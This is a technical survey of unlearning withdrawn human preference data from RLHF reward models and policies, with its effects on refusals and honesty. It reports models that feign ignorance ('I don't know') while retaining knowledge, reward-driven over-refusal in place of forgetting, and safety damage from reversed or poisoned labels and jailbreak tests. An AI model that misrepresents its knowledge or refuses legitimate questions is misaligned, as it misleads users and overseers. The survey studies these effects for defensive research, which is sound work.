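Randomly deleting even 10% of the pairs lowered the models' safety scores by only about 1 point. The gains from deleting the lowest-scoring pairs were also small, but safety scores were higher than after random deletion at all five deletion sizes, so the ranking probably had some value. The chat scores are noisy. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose by 3.6 points with a random 4% of the data deleted, but was back to its original value with 8% deleted.

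Reversing the highest-scoring pairs seriously damaged safety. Reversing just 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Chat performance did not suffer, so a test of ordinary conversation would not have detected the damage.

A withdrawal deletes labels instead of reversing them, and the difference is large. Deleting a pair removes a gradient of size $\sigma(-\Delta)$ times $\nabla\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. Reversing it also adds a gradient of size $\sigma(\Delta)$ in the same harmful direction. Since $\sigma(-\Delta)+\sigma(\Delta)=1$, reversing one pair has

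$$\frac{1}{\sigma(-\Delta)}=1+e^{\Delta}$$

times the initial effect of deleting it. For a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by 2 points, this is about 8.4. Losing 510 strong safety comparisons should therefore do much less damage than reversing them. Shi and colleagues did not delete the highest-scoring pairs, which would have been the closest test of losing a safety specialist's work.

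Some human preferences work against safety. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals. Relabelling the harmful examples in LMArena's data improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. If those voters withdrew their data, a model trained on the rest might refuse more harmful requests. Withdrawing votes that favoured refusals could have the opposite effect.

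### Whether wanted behaviour is equally diffuse

The sycophancy experiments are encouraging for a developer who expects small withdrawals, but they concern an unwanted trait. Models also wrote all the answers and determined the preferences, and the trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers have yet to test whether honesty or appropriate refusal is spread as widely across human comparisons as sycophancy was in these experiments.

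The training signal for refusal may be concentrated in fewer examples than the signal for other behaviours. When Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding demonstrations, it picked up several general assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, but did not become more likely to refuse. Refusal apparently needed its own examples. Shi and colleagues' random deletions had little effect on safety, but this doesn't show that the signal was diffuse, because deleting 10% of pairs at random leaves about 90% of the important ones in place even when they are few.

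A developer could test whether refusals depend on a few comparisons or many by retraining once without a random group of comparisons and once without an equally large group of those that seem most important for refusals. If refusals depend on a few comparisons, the second model should refuse much less often than the first. Similar refusal rates would suggest that refusals depend on many, but only if the method used to rank the comparisons has already worked on a behaviour known to depend on a few.

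### When one source leaves

A diffuse behaviour can still change if a whole source withdraws, because everything from that source may carry the same signal. Blank and colleagues trained a model only on the 125,000 Dolci pairs in which GPT-4.1 had judged answers from many different models. It gave in to 21.1% of objections, compared with 31.6% for the full dataset. Leaving out the Qwen pairs therefore removed more than half of the increase in sycophancy, even though deleting the 60,000 pairs that ranked highest for it had not helped. (The judged set also left out Dolci's 10,000 multi-turn pairs.)

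Withdrawing the judged pairs instead would have made the model more sycophantic, since the Qwen pairs alone gave 38.1%. The two withdrawals are almost the same size but have opposite effects. Demonstrations follow a milder version of this pattern. In *AgentAlign* (2025), a model lost most of its safety when the harmful requests were removed from its training data, while removing data from third parties changed its scores relatively little.

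Removing whole sources also worked on the more concentrated behaviour in OLMo 2. Leaving out four of the 20 models that wrote the answers had a larger effect than deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, but it probably also removed far more pairs. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, would have included an answer from at least one of the four.

An individual annotator usually contributes much less than this. In the sycophancy experiment, the results with 75,000 and 100,000 pairs differed by 1.9 points. At that rate, removing an average MultiPref annotator's 440 pairs from 100,000 would change the result by about 0.03 points, which is too small for any practical test to detect. Removing a supplier whose annotators all worked from the same guidelines could have a far larger effect, because it contributed more pairs and its annotators may consistently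 favor something that the remaining annotators do not.

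## Removing comparisons from a trained reward model and policy

A developer who cannot afford to retrain has to edit the existing models. Removing preference comparisons usually means editing several models, because the reward model learned from the comparisons directly, the policy learned from the reward model, and other models may have learned from the policy.

### Where a comparison's influence goes

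*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how human comparisons influenced the policy in one of NVIDIA's open models. The team trained a 235-billion-parameter judge on human preferences from HelpSteer3 and LMArena, along with synthetic safety data. Given two answers, the judge lists their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair. The policy then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Judging every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so the team arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. An answer's reward came mainly from its average score in its two comparisons. One human comparison in the judge's training data could therefore slightly change the rewards of many answers that no human saw.

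The policy can go on to teach another model, a process called distillation. In the version that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, the student model writes an answer and receives a reward for each token (a word or part of a word):

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. One of the three teachers was trained with RLHF. After 52 steps, the student's score on hard prompts in a chat benchmark rose from 71.5 to 85.5, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. This kind of distillation uses neither the comparisons nor the reward model, so a developer could delete both without changing the student's behavior.

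The influence can also pass from one company to another. The demonstrations for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* include 4.9 million chat examples with answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, so any feedback that shaped GPT-OSS indirectly affected NVIDIA's model. Preference labels can also depend on other companies' models. For the reward dataset in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, described what a good answer to each prompt should contain and wrote annotation guidelines.

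Few developers could trace all of this. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets and work out where their contents came from. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them, most of them poorly documented. One collection, open-instruct-v1, included the same source more than once, and 46% of its records were redundant. Deleting a person's record from one source could leave an identical copy in another. The researchers' map connects whole datasets, so a developer could not use it to identify which records descend from a particular annotator's work.

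The retrained reference would conventionally keep any labels that the old policy generated, because they belong to the retain set. Under a stricter reading, generating those labels is part of the training procedure, so the new policy would have to generate them again.

### Why editing the reward model is not enough

The deployed policy computes its answer to a prompt from its own weights, $\theta$. The reward model's weights, $\phi$, affect the output only if the developer also uses the reward model to choose between finished answers. Editing $\phi$ after training therefore does not change the answers the policy generates.

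The formula for the best RLHF policy shows how much the answers ought to change. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so if an edit changes the reward of each answer $y$ by $\delta(x,y)$, the odds of $y$ against another answer $y'$ should change by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta(x,y)-\delta(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the policy refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. Removing some comparisons lowers the reward for refusing, relative to complying, by 0.2 points. Retuning the policy should then lower the odds of refusing by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, from 9 to about 1.2, so that it refuses about 55% of the time. Until the developer retunes it, the deployed policy will still refuse 90% of the time. It would pass a safety test, but it would still reflect the removed comparisons.

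This calculation assumes that training includes the KL penalty and reaches its optimum. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* drops the penalty, so the formula does not apply there. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer has to edit the policy itself.

### Why gradient ascent teaches the opposite preference

Gradient ascent is a common way to edit a trained model. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, and ascent raises it again to try to undo what the model learned. For a preference comparison, raising the loss pushes the model toward favoring the response that the annotator rejected.

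For a comparison with reward margin $\Delta$ (the preferred answer's lead in score), the gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-\Delta)\nabla\Delta$. Ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights along this gradient, so the change is

$$\delta\phi_{\text{ascent}}=-\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

If the developer instead swaps the label and trains as usual, the change is

$$\delta\phi_{\text{reversed}}=-\eta\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

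Both updates push the weights in the same direction, and they differ only in size:

| Margin $\Delta$ | Size of ascent update, $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Size of reversed-label update, $\sigma(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent starts with small updates because the model has already learned the comparison well. The updates grow as the margin falls, and are largest once the model favours the answer that the annotator rejected. Training on the reversed label starts with large updates that shrink as the model learns the new label.

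Suppose a comparison's prompt asks for help with fraud and the annotator preferred a refusal. The margin $\Delta$ is 2, and retraining without the comparison would lower it only to 1.7, because many other refusals remain in the data. (These numbers are invented.) If each ascent step lowers the margin by $0.1\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, the reward model reaches 1.7 after about 22 steps, but the developer cannot tell from the loss that this is the place to stop. If the developer continues, the model scores the two answers equally after about 84 steps in total, and after another 29 it scores helping with the fraud 2 points higher than refusing.

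The developer wants to raise the loss on each removed example only to the level it would have in a model retrained without the removed examples, but does not know that level, which differs from one example to the next. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. Using a single stopping time for all the examples will leave some partly learned and raise the loss too far on others.

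### When forgetting moves a model away from retraining

The right target is often close to where the model already is. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove this for forget sets chosen at random. If the forget set $S$ contains $|S|$ examples, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its accuracy on fresh data by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

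$$2\exp(-2|S|\epsilon^2).$$

If a reward model retrained without the withdrawn comparisons agrees with 70% of fresh human labels, it should also agree with about 70% of the withdrawn labels. For 1,000 withdrawn comparisons, the chance that the two rates differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. An unlearning method that drives agreement on the withdrawn labels down to 20% has made the model less like the retrained one.

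People do not withdraw at random, so the researchers also studied structured forget sets. They used logistic regression, which is equivalent to training only the final layer of a Bradley-Terry reward model, and replaced the usual loss with an exponential one to simplify the mathematics. They combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, a common method intended to protect the rest of the model's behaviour. They prove that, for a range of forget-set sizes, this method moves the weights in the opposite direction from retraining, so leaving the original model unchanged would be better.

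This happens because the withdrawn and retained examples share features, so ascent on the withdrawn ones also cancels what the model learned from the retained ones. In the ten-comparison example, ascent on the three withdrawn votes would cancel three of the five remaining votes for the safe answer, giving $w=0$ where retraining gives 0.916. Refusals written or chosen under the same guidelines overlap in this way, so a developer who applies ascent to one annotator's refusals should expect to weaken the others.

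Ascent can work in favourable conditions. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step can remove one training example from a linear model or a small network. This is consistent with the fraud example, where the first 22 steps also moved the model in the right direction. But when Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried many step sizes and stopping times on image classifiers, most runs either changed the model very little or broke it. In one of the better cases, some runs that mixed ascent with ordinary training removed 0.2% of the data, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

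### Estimating where to stop

One solution is to estimate the missing target. Georgiev and colleagues use data attribution to predict what a retrained model would output, then tune the existing model to match those predictions. For a preference comparison, the loss could be $(\Delta-\hat\Delta)^2$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted margin after retraining. With $\hat\Delta=1.7$ in the fraud example, the updates would shrink to zero as $\Delta$ approached 1.7, and if $\Delta$ overshot, later updates would move it back.

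In tests on image classifiers, matching the true outputs of retrained models took less than 5% of the computation needed for retraining. Those outputs are not available in practice, and predicting them takes a lot of computation. The team fitted its most accurate predictors to between 1,000 and 40,000 models, each trained on a different subset of the data. A predictor based on influence functions needed much less computation but worked less well. For forget sets that were not random, the predictions had to include each example's effect on other examples as well as on itself. Errors in the attribution method would also carry over to the tuned model. If the method underestimates the effect of a large withdrawal, as influence functions usually do, the model will keep some of the influence it was supposed to lose.

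Matching outputs may still not be enough if the developer continues to train the model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs but disagree after one more training step because they rely on different features. The paper also constructs a dataset in which a small forget set exactly cancels a useful pattern in the rest of the data. The original model relies on a shortcut and never learns the pattern, while a model retrained without the forget set does learn it. Similarly, a reward model might judge answers by their polite tone because a few annotators' labels about harm contradicted everyone else's. Removing those labels properly would mean teaching the model to recognise harm, which takes more than erasure.

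On that constructed dataset, gradient ascent eventually balanced the shortcut and the new pattern correctly, but in some cases it needed nearly as much training as retraining from scratch. Training on random labels never reached the right balance, even when combined with further training on the retain set.

### Negative preference optimization

Another approach accepts that the target is unknown and makes overshooting less harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from the DPO loss and drop the preferred answer, so that the text to be forgotten takes the place of the rejected one. With $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning, the loss is

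$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent update for each example multiplied by a weight,

$$W_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_0(y\mid x)^\beta}=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right).$$

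The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. It is 0.24 when the expression inside $\sigma$ is −2, and 0.04 when the expression is −4. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and negative preference optimization (NPO) becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, gradient ascent provably moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

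"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Models trained with gradient ascent soon produced gibberish. Only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set, the data to be kept, made a model forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its general ability and giving answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Training on the retain set improved both forgetting and general ability, but giving it too much weight made the forgetting worse.

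TOFU is an easier case than refusals in one respect. A model retrained without the data about an invented author can't learn the author's birthplace, so making the right answer unlikely brings the original model closer to the retrained one. But a model retrained without one annotator's refusals would probably still learn to refuse from other annotators' examples, so making refusals unlikely would probably move the original model further from the retrained one.

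Zhang and colleagues did not apply NPO to preference comparisons, but a natural version would replace the log-probability ratio with the change in the reward margin since unlearning began. With $\Delta_0$ for the original margin, the loss for one comparison is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta(\Delta-\Delta_0)}\right),$$

and its updates have size $2\sigma(\beta(\Delta-\Delta_0))$. In the fraud example with $\beta=1$, this is 1 at the start, 0.85 at the retrained margin of 1.7, 0.24 when the two answers score equally and 0.04 when the harmful answer leads by 2 points. The update slows down, but not at the retrained margin. Given enough steps, the reward model would still come to favour the harmful answer unless training on the remaining refusals held it back.

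### Removing the comparisons behind a bad answer

Liu and colleagues' method edits the reward model and then retunes the policy. It aims to improve a model by finding and removing the comparisons that led to its bad answers. The method was tested on human preferences instead of invented facts.

The researchers used a public Anthropic dialogue dataset with 112,000 training examples and a summarisation dataset with 92,900. They used 20% of each dataset for demonstrations, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. The trained policy answered 500 validation prompts, and an outside reward model scored the answers. People judged a sample of 50 to set the threshold below which a score counted as unsatisfactory. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it.

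To trace a bad answer, the method represents it by a feature vector, $\phi(\bar x,\bar y)$, taken from the last layer before the reward model computes its score. (In this formula, $\phi$ stands for features, not weights.) Each training comparison has the vector $d_i=\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$. The method looks for nearby comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the bad answer's features:

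$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)=\sum_i\omega_i d_i,\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\omega_i=1.$$

It adds comparisons one at a time, nearest first, until a weighted average of their features exactly matches the bad answer's features. Because the final layer is linear, the bad answer's reward is then the same weighted average of the comparisons' margins. For example, margins of 2, 3 and 1 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.1. If no average of the training comparisons matches the features exactly, it uses the closest one.

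This decomposition describes the finished reward model. It does not predict what would happen without those comparisons, because other comparisons may have taught the same thing and the features came from training on the whole dataset. The reasoning also depends on the reward model giving its training comparisons high margins, but it does not do so for those it still ranks wrongly.

In one example, a user asked what to wear to a job interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings or jeans with a cropped sweater. One comparison behind this answer came from a conversation about comfortable casual clothes, in which the annotator preferred an answer recommending leggings. That judgement was sound and became misleading only when the model applied it to an interview.

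Next, the method applies gradient ascent to the selected comparisons in the reward model. For OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, it selected 1,073 of 44,800 comparisons, or 2.4%. Finally, it tunes the policy $\pi$ with the edited reward, $r_u$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \bar D_u,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\bar\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \bar D\setminus\bar D_u}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

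Here $\bar D$ is the set of validation prompts, $\bar D_u$ contains those with bad answers, and $\pi_0$ is the original policy. The method optimizes for higher reward only on the prompts in $\bar D_u$. The KL term discourages changes to the policy on the other prompts, because the researchers expected the edited reward model to be less reliable there.

### What the improvement shows

The table shows how often each policy's answer beat one from the model trained only on demonstrations, using separate test prompts. The policies were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

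| Model and task | Reward model as judge, before → after | GPT-4 as judge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, dialogue | 68.3% → 76.4% | 68.0% → 78.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 69.8% → 75.8% | 67.5% → 76.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% |

The gains judged by GPT-4 are more convincing than those judged by the reward models, because the same reward models had also identified the bad answers for the method to correct.

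According to the reward model, the new OPT-1.3B policy beat the old one on 76.5% of the validation prompts with bad answers and 73.4% of all validation prompts. Since 29.4% of the prompts had bad answers, the new policy must have won on about 72% of the rest. Most of the good answers therefore seem to have improved, contrary to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that they may have become slightly worse. Some may still have deteriorated.

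The KL term was essential. Without it, the OPT-1.3B policy won on 88.2% of the bad prompts but only 43.7% of all prompts, which implies that it won on about 25% of the prompts the original policy had answered well. A developer who looked only at the bad prompts would have thought the version without the KL term was better.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of unlearning. The new policy also received extra training on the prompts where it had done badly, and the researchers did not give another policy the same training with the original reward model. They also did not unlearn a random set of comparisons of the same size. Either control would have helped show whether the improvement came from removing those particular comparisons.

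Neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares the result with retraining. Liu and colleagues reject retraining partly because of its cost and because it would remove the selected comparisons' influence everywhere, including on prompts where they help. In the interview example, they would want the model to stop recommending leggings for interviews but keep recommending them for casual wear. An annotator who withdraws that comparison is asking for its influence to end in both cases, so the method could achieve what Liu and colleagues intend without fulfilling the annotator's request.

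### Adapting the method to a withdrawal

The results also depend on having removed comparisons that were doing harm, and a withdrawal may remove good ones. If a safety specialist withdrew 1,000 comparisons in which refusals were preferred, gradient ascent could teach the reward model to favour the harmful answers. Tuning the policy to maximise the edited reward model's scores would then teach it to give those answers. In their statement on societal impact, Liu and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately unlearn useful data to poison a model. A developer could cause similar damage by accident.

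The KL term keeps the new policy close to the original one on prompts where its behavior should not change. But the original policy learned from the withdrawn comparisons, so a stronger constraint preserves more of their influence. The term would protect refusals but leave the withdrawal incomplete.

A safer adaptation would retrain the reward model on the retain set and then use it to retune the existing policy. The KL penalty would be measured from the model trained on demonstrations, as in ordinary RLHF. This avoids gradient ascent. In theory, the best policy for a given reward and reference model does not depend on where tuning starts, so enough tuning would remove the comparisons' influence. Real training stops before that optimum, so some of the old policy's behavior could remain. The developer would also have to replace any labels the old policy generated and redo any distillation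 from it.

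## Side effects of approximate unlearning on safety behaviour

An approximate method that removes a person's feedback may also change the model's refusals or honesty in ways that retraining without that feedback would not. The original model is often the wrong baseline for measuring these side effects, because a successful withdrawal may itself require some change in behaviour.

### Telling damage from ordinary change

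Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, encountered a version of this problem while trying to stop removed knowledge from returning during later fine-tuning. Their defence simulates fine-tuning and penalises any recovery of the removed facts. A KL penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of a reference model. If the reference is the model from before the simulated fine-tuning, the KL penalty also discourages anything useful that the fine-tuning taught. They therefore apply the weight change from the simulated fine-tuning to the reference as well, so that the KL penalty covers only what the defence added.

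Write $q_0$ for the reference's predictions before the weight change, $q_\Delta$ for its predictions afterwards, and $p$ for those of the defended model. The two penalties have gradients that differ by one term:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,p)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\Delta\,\|\,p)+\nabla\sum_y\big(q_\Delta(y)-q_0(y)\big)\log p(y).$$

The last term pulls the model back towards its old predictions even when the defence has done no damage.

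The researchers tested the old and updated references on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget facts about invented authors. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model's recovery score on the rest was 23.9 with the old reference and 25.0 with the updated one, compared with 45.4 without any defence. Scores on retained facts were also nearly equal, at about 93, but they did not show that the old reference made the model worse at learning a new task. When the researchers trained the models to classify news stories, accuracy reached 78.9% with the old reference, compared with 85.2% with the updated one and 82.0% without the defence.

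The same algebra applies to a withdrawal if $q_0$ is the original policy and $q_\Delta$ is the retrained reference. The last term is then the data effect, which a penalty for departing from the original model would penalize as if it were damage. A developer has no retrained model to use as the reference, but might be able to use outputs predicted by data attribution instead. The study removed facts and did not measure refusals or honesty.

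### General damage and later drift

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals after unlearning harmful material, which was meant to make models refuse more often. Gradient ascent raised the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 79.6% to 86.9%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge from 66.6% to 63.4% and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 10.3 to 17.8. Large updates can cause such damage because many behaviours depend on the same weights.

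Their own method shrinks the update to each weight by two factors:

$$M_1=\frac{1}{1+\alpha f},\qquad M_2=\frac{1}{1+\beta h}.$$

Here $f$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on retained data are to the weight, and $h$ is 1 if the weight did not originally promote the harmful output and 0 if it did. With $\beta=20$, a weight that did not promote the output receives at most about 5% of its usual update. The researchers restrict these weights because unlearning can turn them into suppressors, which hide a behaviour without removing its source and are easily disrupted by later training.

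The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts refused before and after further fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | Both factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% → 54.8% | 79.6% → 57.7% | 91.0% → 88.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6% → 70.7% | 86.9% → 78.6% | 93.9% → 91.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 67.4% → 56.9% | 84.3% → 62.8% | 89.1% → 87.9% |

The original models also lost 8 to 11 points, so some drift happens without unlearning. The Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent lost no more than its original did, but the two Qwen models unlearned the same way lost about 22 points, which suggests that unlearning made their refusals more fragile. When the researchers dropped $M_2$ on Qwen2.5-3B, the model still refused 90.5% of the prompts at first, but only 81.2% after fine-tuning.

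These figures have some weaknesses. The paper describes the fine-tuning data as benign in one place and as part of the forget set in another. It counts any answer containing certain words as a refusal, and its main results include no test of harmless requests, so over-refusal may explain part of the increase.

If unlearning only suppressed what the model learned from withdrawn safety feedback, later fine-tuning might also bring back both the refusals and the contributor's influence.

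### Refusing instead of forgetting

Tests of forgetting usually count how many questions about the removed material a model answers correctly. A model can pass by refusing every question on the subject, and training may reward this.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 models stop revealing facts about real people. Ideally, a model would still discuss the wider topic without giving the facts away. The researchers compared four rewards, after a short round of training on demonstrations of such answers. These are the median results for the 3-billion-parameter model across ten forgetting targets:

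| What the reward favoured | Refused or avoided the topic | Useful broad answer | Leaked the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out listed words | 73.3% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Leaving out listed words and not refusing | 32.5% | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| Broad answers without the facts, scored by a judge model | 82.5% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Refusing | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |

All four rewards improved the standard forgetting score, so it could not separate a useful model from one that refused everything. The categories overlap because an answer can avoid the specific subject and still give useful information about the broader one.

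The effect of a reward also depended on the model's size. When the reward only favoured leaving out listed words, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused or avoided the topic 98% of the time, compared with 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which leaked the facts in half its answers. A developer who tested a method on a small model could therefore expect over-refusal but get incomplete forgetting in a larger one.

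Other methods teach refusal deliberately. *RULE* (2025) trains a model to refuse questions about the forgotten material and relies on reinforcement learning to extend this to reworded questions. Such refusals can spread to neighbouring topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about forgotten topics, then collected 4,000 responses to related questions that the model should still have answered. Of these responses, 4.2% were refusals or repetitive fragments of refusals. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

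A model that says "I don't know" may also be misrepresenting what it knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A model trained to answer "I don't know" often still chose the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The team then applied similar training to a model that had already lost the knowledge. This model refused 63.4% of the questions at first, but maintained its refusal after a follow-up for only 26.2% of all the questions.

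After unlearning with gradient-ascent methods, models favoured the last option in a multiple-choice test, which made them appear to admit ignorance. They chose it very often when it read "I don't know", and about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". Once the researchers shuffled the options, a model trained with negative preference optimization picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

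Honesty on other subjects also changed, though not always for the worse. One method lowered a score for resisting misleading examples from 53.4 to 46.8. It also raised the rate at which the model agreed with its own answers from 87.9% to 91.5%, so a single honesty score would have hidden one of these changes.

### Behaviours that share internal features

Unlearning can also change a behaviour because the model represents it with some of the same activations as the removed material. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that remove knowledge by shifting a model's activations on the forget set in a chosen direction. They used forget sets on biology and cybersecurity, and tested whether the choice of direction affected truthfulness.

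Zephyr-7B originally answered 39.0% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Shifting activations in a random direction left the score at 38.4%. Shifting them in a direction associated with truthful answers raised it to 44.9%, and removing the component in that direction lowered it to 26.1%. The forget set contained no material about truthfulness in any of these cases.

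A random direction has little effect because it is unlikely to line up with any particular concept. For a random unit vector $u$ and a concept's unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions, the researchers prove that

$$\Pr\big(|u^\top v|\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

for values of $\epsilon$ that are not too small. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the two vectors have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 is at least 98.8%. A developer who removes one annotator's refusals cannot rely on this protection, since those refusals probably share features with everyone else's.

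Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, measured how far such effects spread. They unlearned refusals on one topic in two 7-billion-parameter models and checked refusals on six others. When the topic was cybersecurity, the main side effect on Mistral was that refusals on general safety fell from 94% to 64%. Refusals of biased requests barely changed. When the topic was general safety, the damage was much wider:

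| Requests outside the unlearned topic | Mistral, refused before → after | Qwen, refused before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% | 93.0% → 13.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% | 100% → 62.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| Harmless requests | 42.0% → 34.5% | 51.5% → 10.5% |

Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 1 point or less, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the loss. Before unlearning, Mistral's internal representation of general safety overlapped broadly with those of the other topics, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of general safety. The side effects followed the same pattern. A developer could measure this overlap in advance to choose which refusals to test most carefully, although two topics are not enough to show how well the overlap predicts the damage.

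This is the closest of these experiments to withdrawing safety feedback, but its forget set consisted of refusals that the models had just generated, not records from their training data, so no retrained reference exists. Its aim was also to reduce refusals in general, whereas a withdrawal should preserve any refusals that other people's feedback still supports.

### When unlearning improves alignment

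Removing feedback can also improve a model. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues unlearned ordinary human comparisons from a policy trained with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred Pythia-2.8B's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model 66.8% of the time before unlearning and 80.1% after. These overall preferences do not show whether refusals or honesty changed.

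Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, asked which bad examples are most worth unlearning. Let $J$ be the model's average score from a reward model and $\ell$ the log-probability of a bad answer. Suppose unlearning lowers $\ell$ with weight $\omega$, while a penalty of strength 1 on the squared change in the weights keeps the update small. The score then changes by about

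$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J^\top\nabla\ell.$$

Unlearning a bad answer helps when making that answer more likely would lower the score, so that the gradients of the answer's likelihood and the score point in opposite directions. It does harm when the gradients point in the same direction, which can happen if the bad answer shares useful features with good ones.

To see how often this happens, the team unlearned 150 random groups of 32 bad examples from Llama 2, using three datasets: SafeRLHF (harmful answers), UltraFeedback (helpfulness) and HaluEval (invented facts). Unlearning some groups improved the model, while unlearning others made it worse. In SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, a few examples accounted for most of the expected gain, and most examples offered almost none. On UltraFeedback, unlearning the examples with the largest expected gains worked better than unlearning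 random ones, and the advantage grew with the number removed.

The team therefore developed a method that selects bad examples and weights them by their expected benefit. On SafeRLHF, the team compared this method with retraining. The table gives one of the four measures of attack success, and lower values are safer.

| Model | Original | Retrained without the bad examples | Gradient ascent on all of them | Gradient ascent with selection and weights |
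|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 83.7% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 | 84.8% | 74.0% | 82.9% | 16.2% |

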